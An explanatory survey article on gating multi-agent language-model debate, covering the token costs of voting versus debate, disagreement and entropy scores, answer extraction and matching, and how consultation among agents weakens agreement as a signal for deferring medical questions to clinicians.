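# When language-model agents should debate: disagreement as a trigger, and how reliable it is

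## Independent answers, votes and debates

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns, so the same model can answer the same question differently on two runs. Developers use this variation by combining the answers of several *agents*, which are running copies of a language model, each with its own prompt and sometimes a different underlying model.

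A developer can combine the agents' answers by choosing the most common one, or by using *multi-agent debate*, in which the agents read one another's reasoning and then answer again. Debate corrects some wrong answers but also makes some right ones wrong, and it can cost more than ten times as much as a single answer. A developer who does not want to pay that for every question needs a rule for choosing which ones to debate. The rule might be based on whether the agents' first answers differ, how confident one agent seems, or what the agents report about their own agreement.

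### One question, three procedures

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. Each face of a cube is labelled with a positive integer, and each corner is labelled with the product of the three faces that meet there. The corner numbers add up to 1001. Is the sum of the face numbers (A) 18, (B) 13, (C) 1001 or (D) 31? The answer is D. The corner total equals the product of the three sums of opposite faces, and 1001 splits into three such factors only as 7 × 11 × 13, which add up to 31. Three copies of ChatGPT, working separately, answered A, C and D.

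A single-answer system sends one request to the model, known as a model call, and returns the answer. If the call had gone to the first agent, the user would have got A.

A *majority vote* over three agents takes three calls. No agent sees another's answer, and the system returns the most common answer. On the cube question the vote splits three ways, and breaking the tie at random gives the right answer one time in three. More votes would help if D is the model's most likely answer. Suppose each agent picks D 40 per cent of the time and each of the other options 20 per cent of the time. One agent is then right 40 per cent of the time, a vote of three about 45 per cent and a vote of nine about 60 per cent, with ties broken at random. A majority vote over repeated samples from one model is called *self-consistency*.

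That arithmetic assumes that the agents err independently, and they may not. Answers are independent here in the sense that no agent has seen another's. Agents built on the same model can still make the same mistake, and if their most likely answer is wrong, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

The standard debate begins with the same three calls. The system then pastes the other two agents' full solutions into each agent's prompt and asks the agent to examine them alongside its own and give an updated answer. This takes three more calls, for a total of six. On the cube question, all three agents answered D after this round, so the final vote returned D.

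One such exchange is a *debate round*. Papers count rounds differently, which makes it easy to misread how many calls a debate takes. Du and colleagues label the independent answers "Round 1", so a two-round debate among three agents in their figures contains one exchange and takes six calls. Other papers count only the exchanges, so a two-round debate among three agents takes nine calls.

### Why debate costs more than its calls suggest

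Calls in a debate are longer than calls for independent answers. An agent answering alone reads the question and writes a reply, while an agent in a debate also reads its own earlier reply and everyone else's. If the question takes 100 tokens and each reply takes 200, an independent answer involves reading and writing 300 tokens. An answer in the first exchange involves 900, for the question, three earlier replies and the new one. If the agents keep the whole transcript in view, an answer in the second exchange involves 1,500.

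| Procedure | Model calls | Tokens read and written |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 300 |
| Vote over three answers | 3 | 900 |
| Debate, three agents, one exchange | 6 | 3,600 |
| Vote over nine answers | 9 | 2,700 |
| Debate, three agents, two exchanges | 9 | 8,100 |

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *S²-MAD*, put this into a formula. For M agents, T rounds (the independent answers count as one), a question of Q tokens and replies of at most C tokens, the total grows in line with

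MTQ + (M²T + MT²)C.

The M²T term comes from every agent reading every other agent's reply in every round, and the MT² term comes from each agent carrying its own past replies forward. Doubling the number of agents therefore roughly quadruples the tokens used to read peers' replies. In their measurements with GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a single answer took about 240 tokens and a debate of five agents over four rounds took 26,900. That debate makes 20 calls. Twenty independent answers would have taken about 4,800 tokens, and 40 took 9,640.

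Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found the same gap on 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They compared a debate between three agents, with two exchanges, to nine independent answers. The two procedures wrote almost the same amount of text, but the debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

Debate's token penalty shrinks when the question is long and the answers are short. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) used questions that came with roughly 2,000 tokens of source passages. A seven-call debate used 2.4 times as many tokens as a three-call vote, about what the call counts predict, because rereading the passages accounted for most of the tokens. The penalty grows with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. With one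 such model, Qwen3-8B, *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports 22,346 tokens per question for debate on a set of hard arithmetic problems, against 1,811 for a single agent.

### Where the procedures come from

Self-consistency was the first of these methods. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 answers per question and kept the most common. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. Their explanation was that correct lines of reasoning, even quite different ones, tend to reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. The method needs answers that software can match, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters better than essays.

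The now standard form of debate followed a year later. Du and colleagues reported that three debating agents solved 85 per cent of 100 GSM8K problems, compared with 81 per cent for a vote over three answers and 77 per cent for a single agent. But debate used at least twice as many model calls as the vote.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reran the comparison on the full test set of 1,319 problems, again with GPT-3.5, and gave both sides the same number of answers. With six answers each, debate scored 83.2 per cent and voting 85.3, and with nine, debate scored 83.0 and voting 88.2. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) treated a vote as a debate with zero rounds, which isolates what the exchange adds. Across seven benchmarks and two small models, the vote before any exchange accounted for most of the gain that earlier work had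 credited to debate. Ferreira and colleagues' matched comparison also ended in ties or small losses for debate.

The results are mixed. *MADIAVE* (2025) compared methods for inferring product attributes that a shop listing implies but does not state. With ten GPT-4o calls for each method, debate scored 87.9 per cent, voting 86.7 and a single answer 85.7. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, notes that equal-budget comparisons can favour debate at some budgets and self-consistency at others. Still, the case for debating every question looks weak, so attention has shifted to choosing which questions to debate.

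### The gate and its two errors

A *gate* is the rule that determines, for each question, whether a debate starts. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first gate based on an agent's confidence in its initial answer. Other gates compare several independent answers.

A gate can make two kinds of error. In a *missed debate*, it accepts a wrong answer that debate would have corrected. In a *needless debate*, it triggers a debate that wastes tokens without improving the final answer. In some needless debates, the agents also change a right answer to a wrong one, which is called a *corruption*. The opposite change, from wrong to right, is a *correction*.

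Hu and colleagues ran both a three-answer vote and a debate on 300 questions from MuSiQue, a test whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small one. Their published figures give these counts:

| | Debate ends right | Debate ends wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vote right | 84 | 37 |
| Vote wrong | 47 | 132 |

Voting alone gets 121 questions right, and debating everything gets 131. A gate that made no errors would start only the 47 debates that correct a wrong vote, and would get 168 right. A gate misses a debate when it skips one of those 47, and starts a needless one when it debates any of the other 253 questions. In 37 of those 253, the debate would also change a right answer to a wrong one, which is a corruption.

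A gate only needs to detect the wrong answers that debate would fix. On these questions the vote was wrong 179 times, and debate fixed only 47 of those. A perfect error detector would reach the full 168 correct answers, since it would never disturb a right one, but it would also run 132 debates that fixed nothing. Sometimes no agent has the missing fact, and discussion does not supply it.

The three votes were not unanimous on 173 questions. Debate corrected 30 of these answers and made 19 right answers wrong, so debating only when the votes differed would give 132 right answers, one more than debating every question. Of the 127 unanimous answers, 61 were wrong, and this rule would miss the 17 that debate corrected.

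Before any debate takes place, a gate needs to predict whether debate would correct the answer. Researchers can label a question only afterwards, by running both procedures on questions with known answers. The label also depends on the model. When Hu and colleagues put the same 300 questions to another small model, Ministral 3 8B, debate corrected 27 answers and corrupted 33. Working gates therefore rely on proxies such as disagreement or confidence, and most studies score these proxies by how well they identify wrong answers, which is easier than predicting whether debate would correct them.

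### Scoring a signal

The usual score is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It measures how often a signal assigns more doubt to a wrong answer than to a right one, across all pairs of one wrong and one right answer, with ties counted as half. Suppose two wrong answers get doubt levels of 90 and 40, and three right answers get 60, 30 and 10. The wrong answer has the higher doubt in five of the six pairs, all except 40 against 60, so the AUROC is five sixths, or 83 on a scale of 0 to 100. Guessing gives 50, and a signal that assigns more doubt to every wrong answer than to any right one gives 100.

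A signal's AUROC depends on what it is meant to find. Disagreement among the three Llama votes can be ranked as lowest when they are unanimous, higher when they split two to one, and highest when all three differ. Calculated from Hu and colleagues' counts, the AUROC of this ranking is about 65 for finding wrong answers and about 56 for finding the answers that debate would correct. The sample has only 47 answers that debate would correct, so the second figure is hard to tell from guessing.

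AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidence scores. *Calibration* is how well those scores match the share of answers that are right, so about 80 per cent of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80 per cent confidence should be right. A model that reports 99 per cent confidence on every right answer and 95 per cent on every wrong one has a perfect AUROC but terrible calibration, and a gate set to start a debate when confidence is below 90 per cent would never start one.

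## Measuring disagreement among answers

To give a gate a disagreement score, a program extracts each agent's final answer, groups the answers that count as the same, and computes the score from the group sizes. The first two steps are usually easy when the answers are single letters, so this section starts with the score.

### Three scores for the same answers

The *share of the leading answer* is the number of times the most common answer appears, divided by the total number of answers. If five agents answer A, A, A, B and C, the share is 3/5, or 0.6.

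*Entropy* measures how widely the answers are spread. If pᵢ is the share of agents that gave answer i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is zero when all the agents agree. For the five answers above, it is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.2 log 0.2), which is 0.95 nats with natural logarithms or 1.37 bits with base-2 logarithms. Papers use both units, so a threshold from one paper may need converting before it can be applied in another.

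*Pairwise disagreement* is the share of pairs of answers that differ. For example, the five answers A, A, A, B and C make ten pairs. Three of those pairs match and seven differ, so the score is 0.7.

A gate then compares the score with a threshold. A unanimity rule starts a debate unless all five answers match. A four-of-five rule accepts the leading answer if at least four agents gave it. Both rules would start a debate if the answers were A, A, A, B, C. The table covers every way five answers can split.

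| Group sizes | Leading share | Entropy (bits) | Pairs that differ | Unanimity rule | Four-of-five rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 of 10 | accept | accept |
| 4, 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 4 of 10 | debate | accept |
| 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 6 of 10 | debate | debate |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.37 | 7 of 10 | debate | debate |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 1.52 | 8 of 10 | debate | debate |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1.92 | 9 of 10 | debate | debate |
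| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 2.32 | 10 of 10 | debate | debate |

The leading share is the same for a 3–2 split and a 3–1–1 split, but the other two scores differ. With three agents, the choice of formula hardly matters, because only three splits are possible and all three scores rank them in the same order. With seven agents, the scores can conflict. A 4–1–1–1 split has a larger leading share than a 3–3–1 split, which suggests less disagreement, but also higher entropy, which suggests more. In both splits, 15 of the 21 pairs of answers differ.

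Entropy thresholds can also depend on options that nobody chose. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, used entropy to decide when to stop a debate, though a gate could apply the same test before one begins. Their debates stop when entropy falls below

θ = H_max (1 − e^(−0.14n)),

where n is the number of agents and H_max is the entropy if every available option were equally popular. For five agents and four options, H_max is 2 bits and θ is 1.01. A 3–2 split therefore stops the debate and a 3–1–1 split does not, although three agents back the leader in each case. With ten options θ rises to 1.67, and the 3–1–1 split now stops the debate too. Bilgin and colleagues chose the constant 0.14 using four-option questions and assumed that it would carry over to others.

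None of these scores shows which agent disagrees with the others. In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) compared a model's main answer with the same model's answer to a reworded prompt and with another model's answer. When the three split two to one, entropy is the same whichever answer differs. But the main answer was wrong 45 per cent of the time when one check matched it, and 79 per cent of the time when the two checks matched each other instead.

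### Extracting the answer

Programs usually find the final answer with a regular expression, a text pattern such as "Final answer:" and whatever follows it. This works only if the agent writes its answer in the expected form. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 open-weight models to end their replies this way. On multiple-choice tests, the medium and large models often had almost no formatting failures. On mathematics questions without options, Llama-3 70B used the wrong format more than 60 per cent of the time, and Qwen-3 32B about 20 per cent.

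Developers often add looser patterns for the program to try when the first one fails. In *ABCD* (2026), the first pattern matched over 95 per cent of replies from most models but only 70 to 80 per cent from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that a layered set of patterns found an answer in 98.7 per cent of 500 replies. About half of the failures were replies that gave several contradictory answers, which better patterns would not have resolved.

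The program also needs a rule for replies in which it finds no answer. Suppose four agents answer A and the fifth reply is unreadable. If the program drops that reply, the remaining answers are unanimous and entropy is zero. If it counts "unreadable" as a separate answer, the split is 4–1 and a unanimity rule triggers a debate. If it substitutes a random letter, as *ABCD* does when scoring models, the answers to a four-option question will appear to disagree three times in four.

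Published studies have handled unreadable replies in all of these ways. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) dropped 17 per cent of replies on average because the program could not extract an answer or a confidence statement. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, kept unreadable replies under a separate label. Bilgin and colleagues left them out of the entropy calculation but counted them against unanimity, so the same five replies could pass one rule and fail the other.

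Dropping unreadable replies is the riskiest of these choices for a gate, because it can make a group look unanimous when only a few agents have answered. This problem is often easy to avoid. After Chejarla asked the model once more to restate its answer in the right format, only 0.18 per cent of main answers remained unreadable.

### Deciding which answers match

Two agents may write the same number as "1/2" and "0.5", or as "1,000" and "1000". A program can handle the second pair by removing thousands separators, but the right rule depends on the language. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a benchmark script that reads every full stop as a decimal point, which causes errors with French and German numbers. Multiple-choice answers can also fail to match if one agent gives the letter and another writes out the option, a problem that *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports in rule-based checking.

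Most measurements of these errors come from programs that compare a model's answer with an answer key, which is the same operation as comparing two agents' answers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning and ran them through four checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites. For one popular library in its default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures. Adding a full stop to an answer could make the library reject it.

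One of the four checkers also made the opposite error. It allowed numbers to differ by one part in 10,000, so it matched 10,001 with 10,000 and accepted every off-by-one answer above that size. A gate with this checker would miss some real disagreements about large numbers.

Xin generated the rewrites with a program, so the acceptance rates do not show how often such variants appear in real replies. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed studies that used models' own answers. Answers accepted by rule-based mathematics checkers were correct at least 99 per cent of the time, but the checkers accepted only 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35 to 58 per cent of correct answers. In a gate, such errors would mostly make matching answers look different and trigger needless debates.

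Whether two answers count as the same can also depend on the order in which a program compares answers. Under Chejarla's rule for dates, "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which do not match each other. A common grouping method compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group. If "2000" comes first, all three answers go into one group. If 1 January comes first, "2000" joins it and 2 February starts a second group.

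### Grouping answers by meaning

Rules that compare strings fail on free text because "Paris" and "It's the French capital, Paris" mean the same thing but share few characters. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a method that three of them had introduced a year earlier. It groups answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, called *semantic entropy*. Two answers usually count as having the same meaning if each *entails* the other, meaning that if one is true the other must be too. A smaller language model trained on pairs of sentences makes that judgement.

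This model sometimes creates disagreement by splitting answers that mean the same thing, and sometimes hides it by merging answers that differ. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports an audit of 100 factual questions with ten answers each, in which the grouping was 94 per cent accurate. Most errors were splits between wordy ways of saying "I don't know". Chejarla checked 200 pairs that a smaller entailment model had merged and judged 8 per cent of the merges clearly wrong, including one that treated "kiwano" and "kiwi" as the same answer.

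Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, got much worse results on pairs they chose to be difficult. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 out of 1 to 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length. The researchers also tested *embeddings*, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that a program can measure how close two texts are. When they changed only the key fact in a correct answer, the original and the contradictory version still had an average similarity of 0.91. So an embedding may miss a contradiction that a gate needs to detect, while an entailment model may treat matching answers as different because one agent wrote more.

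Code needs a different test, because two programs can look nothing alike yet do the same job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave identically. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) therefore runs the programs on a set of test inputs and groups those with identical outputs. Two programs whose outputs differ only on an untested input, such as an empty list, end up in the same group.

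When good test inputs are not available, a language model can compare the code instead. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, found that entailment models put most programs into a single group even when the programs behaved differently, so a gate using those groups would detect almost no disagreement. They replaced the entailment model with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it whether two programs would produce the same outputs. When it judged two programs equivalent, running them confirmed this 93 to 97 per cent of the time. These comparisons require extra model calls, which reduce whatever the gate saves.

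### The same answer for different reasons

None of these scores measures how the agents reached their answers. Two agents might both vote to remove a comment even though one reads it as a sincere threat and the other as a joke containing a slur.

In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tried to measure disagreement among agents in content moderation. They gave five agents running the same model different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and asked each agent whether to keep or remove each of 600 comments from a hate-speech dataset. A program used embeddings to compute the average similarity between the agents' written reasoning. It then classified each comment by whether that similarity passed a threshold and whether the leading decision had enough votes. The dataset also recorded how much human annotators had disagreed about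 each comment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Decisions | Reasoning | Default action | Comments | Mean human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Similar | Accept the decision | 24 | 0.64 |
| Same | Dissimilar | Accept it and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.35 |
| Different | Dissimilar | Seek more information or discuss again | 382 | 0.75 |
| Different | Similar | Send to a person | 76 | 0.78 |

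Under this scheme, agents who split their vote discuss the case further only if their reasoning also differs, since they may have understood the comment differently and could learn from one another. If they reason alike and still decide differently, Wawer and Chudziak suspect a conflict of values, which discussion might hide without resolving. They let other rules override these defaults, for example by sending every high-risk case to a person.

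The evidence for treating the two kinds of split vote differently is thin. Human disagreement was almost the same for both, at 0.75 and 0.78. Wawer and Chudziak compared their four categories with reasoning similarity alone and with chance, but not with a plain vote count, so it is unclear how much the reasoning adds. Embeddings are also a crude measure here because they rate contradictory answers as similar. Human disagreement about hate speech does not measure error, so the results may not carry over to factual questions.

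### How the set-up creates or hides disagreement

The amount of disagreement also depends on the agents' *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before the software picks a token. If two tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent at temperature 1, they have 94 and 6 per cent at temperature 0.5, and 67 and 33 per cent at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token. Five copies of one model with the same prompt should then give the same answer, even if another answer was almost as likely.

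Answers can vary even at temperature 0. Chejarla ran eight open-weight models through a commercial service and repeated the same requests at temperature 0. The answer changed on 7.7 per cent of questions.

Changing the prompt can reveal disagreement that repeated sampling misses. When a model's main answer to an MMLU question was wrong, a fresh sample at temperature 0.8 repeated it 72 per cent of the time. Listing the options in reverse order cut this to 54 per cent. The program has to convert the answer letters back to the original order before comparing them, or it will report false disagreements.

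A different prompt can also make an agent less accurate. On GSM8K, asking the models to write out the equations first lowered their accuracy from 94.6 to 89.9 per cent, so some of the disagreement this prompt produced came from new mistakes on questions the models had already answered correctly.

Random sampling also makes the gate's decision unstable. Chejarla drew two separate sets of five answers to each question at temperature 0.8 and applied a unanimity rule to each set. On 9.9 per cent of questions, one set would trigger debate and the other would not.

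## Agreement before and after agents talk

A program can also compute disagreement scores after the agents have discussed a question. In tests on medical exam questions, these later scores were almost useless for finding wrong answers, even though each agent had had a chance to read the others' objections.

*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well agents' votes before and after a consultation identified wrong answers. The aim was to find a signal for *deferral*, or passing a question to a person, here a clinician, instead of answering it. Debate gates usually rely on the same kind of signal.

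### Nine calls and two sets of votes

The procedure is a simplified version of MedAgents, an earlier system in which language models play medical specialists. It takes nine model calls per question:

1. One call names three specialist roles that suit the question, such as cardiologist.
2. Three separate calls, one per role, analyse the question and choose an answer. These are the first votes.
3. One call summarises the three analyses in a report of three to five sentences.
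4. In three more calls, each agent reads the report and the opening of its own analysis, then keeps or changes its answer. These are the second votes.
5. One call reads the revised positions and chooses the system's final answer.

Nguyen and colleagues ran this with three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. They used 1,272 questions from MedQA-USMLE, which draws on the US medical licensing exam, and 2,000 from VM14K, a Vietnamese medical test. Every question had four options.

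The table shows how the votes changed during consultation. The AUROC figures measure how well agreement identified wrong final answers. Both sets of votes were scored on the same final answers, so the change in AUROC comes from the votes alone.

| Test and model | Unanimous votes (% of questions) | Unanimous and wrong (% of questions) | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Qwen3-32B | 81.2 → 96.8 | 8.2 → 15.0 | 69.2 → 54.3 |
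| MedQA, Llama-3.3-70B | 90.3 → 96.1 | 5.4 → 7.7 | 67.8 → 57.3 |
| MedQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 → 83.7 | 11.2 → 24.3 | 66.9 → 57.2 |
| VM14K, Qwen3-32B | 72.3 → 94.9 | 14.6 → 25.9 | 65.4 → 53.6 |
| VM14K, Llama-3.3-70B | 79.4 → 90.8 | 19.1 → 25.7 | 62.5 → 55.0 |
| VM14K, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 → 65.1 | 14.5 → 30.1 | 62.1 → 56.1 |

Agreement rose in all six settings, and its AUROC fell from 62–69 to 54–57, where 50 is guessing. The system hardly became more accurate. The majority of the first votes was always within 1.2 percentage points of the final answer's accuracy. On MedQA, self-consistency with five samples used fewer tokens than consultation and was 0.9 to 4.4 points more accurate, although the smallest of these differences could be due to chance. On VM14K the two methods were about equally accurate.

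The lost signal matters if, for example, a hospital wants to answer 80 per cent of questions automatically and send the rest to a clinician. With Qwen3-32B on MedQA, choosing which questions to answer automatically at random would give an error rate of 16.7 per cent on those questions. Choosing them by the agents' agreement before consultation lowers the rate to 10.2 per cent, but using their agreement after consultation lowers it only to 15.5 per cent. By then the agents disagree on only 3 per cent of questions, so the hospital has to pick most of the clinician's questions at random from the unanimous ones.

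### Why the signal disappears

When agents vote unanimously after consultation, they may have agreed from the start, or a dissenter may have given way. The answer is much less reliable in the second case. On MedQA, unanimous second votes gave the right final answer 81 to 94 per cent of the time when the first votes had been 3–0, but 58 to 63 per cent when they had been 2–1. A system that uses only the second votes gives both groups the same score.

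Mixing the groups does more harm because dissenters often give way even when they are right. A lone dissenter joined the majority in 59 to 72 per cent of cases when its answer was right, and in 63 to 78 per cent when it was wrong. For Qwen3-32B on MedQA the two rates were 72 and 76 per cent, so agents with the right answer were only slightly less likely to give way.

An example with round numbers, close to that model's results, shows the effect. Of 1,000 questions, 800 get unanimous first votes, and 80 of those answers are wrong. The other 200 questions split two to one. The majority is right on 120 of them, the dissenter is right on 55, and no agent is right on 25. A system that always returns the majority answer gets 160 questions wrong. Split votes produced 80 of these wrong answers but only 120 of the 840 right ones, so a split is a useful warning that the majority answer may be wrong.

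Now suppose 145 of the 200 dissenters join the majority. The system's answers stay the same, but the value of a split vote depends on which dissenters switched.

| | Splits with a right majority | Splits with a wrong majority | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before consultation | 120 | 80 | 68 |
| 145 dissenters switch, at the same rate whether right or wrong | 33 | 22 | 55 |
| Only the 145 wrong dissenters switch | 0 | 55 | 67 |

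The last two rows have equal numbers of unanimous votes. When dissenters switch regardless of who is right, most wrong majorities become unanimous, so disagreement no longer flags those errors. But if only wrong dissenters switch, the majority is wrong in every vote that stays split.

Nguyen and colleagues ran this comparison on their recorded votes. They generated new second votes for the two-to-one questions 200 times under each rule and left all other votes unchanged. When all dissenters switched at the same rate, the AUROC was between 54 and 57, as in the real consultations. When only wrong dissenters switched, it stayed between 61 and 68, even though about as many votes were unanimous. The signal therefore deteriorates because agents give way whether or not they are right, not simply because they agree more.

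Training may be able to make agents more selective about when they give in to a majority. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B on four benchmarks. Agents in a correct minority gave in to a wrong majority 23 to 51 per cent of the time in ordinary debates, depending on the benchmark, and 13 to 18 per cent of the time after training. Trained agents in a wrong minority were also more likely to join a correct majority. If real debates behave like the simulation, debates between agents trained this way should preserve more of the signal.

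The majority's arguments may have little to do with why agents switch. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) compared full debates with simpler conditions and found that most of the lost disagreement came from asking agents to answer a second time and showing them which answers the others had chosen. The rest of the debate made only a small difference. Some changes are not conformity, because an agent may revise its answer without seeing anyone else's (*Not All Flips Are Conformity*, 2026). In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents that gave in to scripted peers still represented their original premise internally, so a unanimous vote can hide remaining disagreement.

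### A mixed panel and full analyses

The loss could have occurred because all three agents ran on the same model or because they communicated only through a short report. Nguyen and colleagues changed each of these features separately and repeated the test on VM14K.

They first tried a *mixed panel*, in which three agents built on different underlying models each took one role. Its first votes were unanimous on 39.6 per cent of questions, compared with 72.3 per cent for three copies of Qwen3-32B. When the mixed panel agreed, it was right 86.3 per cent of the time, against 79.8 per cent for the Qwen copies. Consultation removed nearly all of this advantage. Unanimity roughly doubled to 78.9 per cent, the accuracy of unanimous answers fell to 73.5 per cent, and the AUROC of agreement dropped from 68.1 to 57.4.

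Most of the new agreement came from the weakest model. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 47.5 to 63.1 per cent, while the larger models' accuracy changed by less than one point. A weak agent gets more answers right by adopting a stronger agent's answers, but its vote then adds little independent evidence. The panel's final accuracy was 69.7 per cent, less than one point above Qwen3-32B's first vote alone, although at least one agent had started with the right answer on 85.7 per cent of questions.

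The other variant had no report, and each of three copies of Qwen3-32B read everything the other two had written. The agents were unanimous on 72.5 per cent of questions before the exchange and 92.7 per cent after it, while the AUROC of agreement dropped from 63.3 to 55.3. They ended with a unanimous wrong answer on 23.8 per cent of questions, slightly fewer than the 25.9 per cent in the standard consultation. But this variant used 2.8 times as many tokens as self-consistency and was no more accurate.

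### Gates that use the first votes

The first votes remain useful if the system records them before the agents interact. Among MedQA questions where the second vote was unanimous, agreement in the first votes still separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 63 to 67. Checking whether any agent had changed its vote worked about as well across all MedQA questions, with an AUROC of 64 to 67, but it requires all nine calls.

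Nguyen and colleagues' system stops early if all three initial analyses give the same answer. Stopping early takes four calls, one to choose the roles and three for the analyses, and a full consultation takes five more. The average number of calls is therefore 4 + 5s, where s is the share of questions on which the initial analyses give different answers. The average ranged from 4.5 to 7.0 calls across the six settings, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full procedure in all of them.

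That is a clear saving over consulting on every question, but a simple vote that always stops after the three analyses and returns the most common answer does almost as well. The early exit ranged from 0.8 points less accurate to 1.6 points more accurate than this four-call vote.

The other gate starts with five self-consistency samples. If at least four agree, the system returns their answer. Otherwise, it runs a full consultation. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

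| Test and model | Self-consistency | Always consult | Gated | Questions consulted on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Qwen3-32B | 86.3 | 83.3 | 85.6 | 13 |
| MedQA, Llama-3.3-70B | 91.7 | 90.7 | 91.9 | 5 |
| MedQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 67.1 | 71.3 | 29 |
| VM14K, Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 71.1 | 72.5 | 20 |
| VM14K, Llama-3.3-70B | 69.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 14 |
| VM14K, Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 49.1 | 51.7 | 44 |

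The gate beat always consulting by 0.5 to 4.2 points, although the confidence interval for the smallest gain includes zero. Most of this advantage seems to come from avoiding consultations that would have made the answers worse. The gate clearly beat self-consistency in only one setting, Llama-3.1-8B on VM14K, where it gained 2.0 points. That setting also had the most consultations. The gate uses five calls for the samples and nine more for each consultation, and it averaged about nine calls per question there, compared with five for self-consistency.

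The gate did better in a larger run on all 11,094 four-option VM14K questions, beating self-consistency by 2.8 points with Qwen3-32B and 0.7 with Llama-3.3-70B. But this run probably understated how well self-consistency works, because it used an older set-up that limited each reasoned answer to 512 tokens. In the logged answers, the limit cut off 13 per cent of Qwen3-32B's single reasoned replies, and only about 27 per cent of the cut-off replies were right.

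Agreement among the five samples was also the best signal in the main experiments, with an AUROC of 66 to 78 for finding errors in self-consistency's own answers. Agreement among three of them scored 63 to 74. The samples used a temperature of 0.5 and the consulting agents used 0.3, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of taking more samples. Temperature may have a large effect. On MedQA, three repeats of a letter-only prompt at 0.3 scored 51 to 54 for finding errors in the consultation's final answers. On the same task, a single letter from each of two different models scored 63 to 70 with two calls.

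### Longer discussions

Nguyen and colleagues tested models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on exam questions, with a single round of consultation. They did not test open-ended clinical cases or proprietary models, and they switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. Other researchers have followed longer discussions and also find that agreement spreads quickly.

In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), when groups of three agents started with a two-to-one split and then became unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer 73 to 83 per cent of the time. After twelve rounds of debate, 94 to 99 per cent of the groups that had started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36 per cent when agents reflected on their answers instead of debating. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* reports that every wrong decision was unanimous by the third round, so a gate based on final disagreement would miss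 all of them. In *The Cost of Consensus*, debate also made stated confidence less useful by narrowing the gap between the confidence that models reported for right and wrong answers.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies a medical system that samples eight answers per round and retrieves documents when the answers differ. It stops when all eight match, or after eight rounds. With Qwen3-8B on MedQA, first-round agreement had an AUROC of 67.7, and final agreement had 51.2. Part of this gap comes from the stopping rule, because every discussion that reaches unanimity ends with the same agreement score. The prompt for later rounds also explicitly encourages agreement, with an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy".

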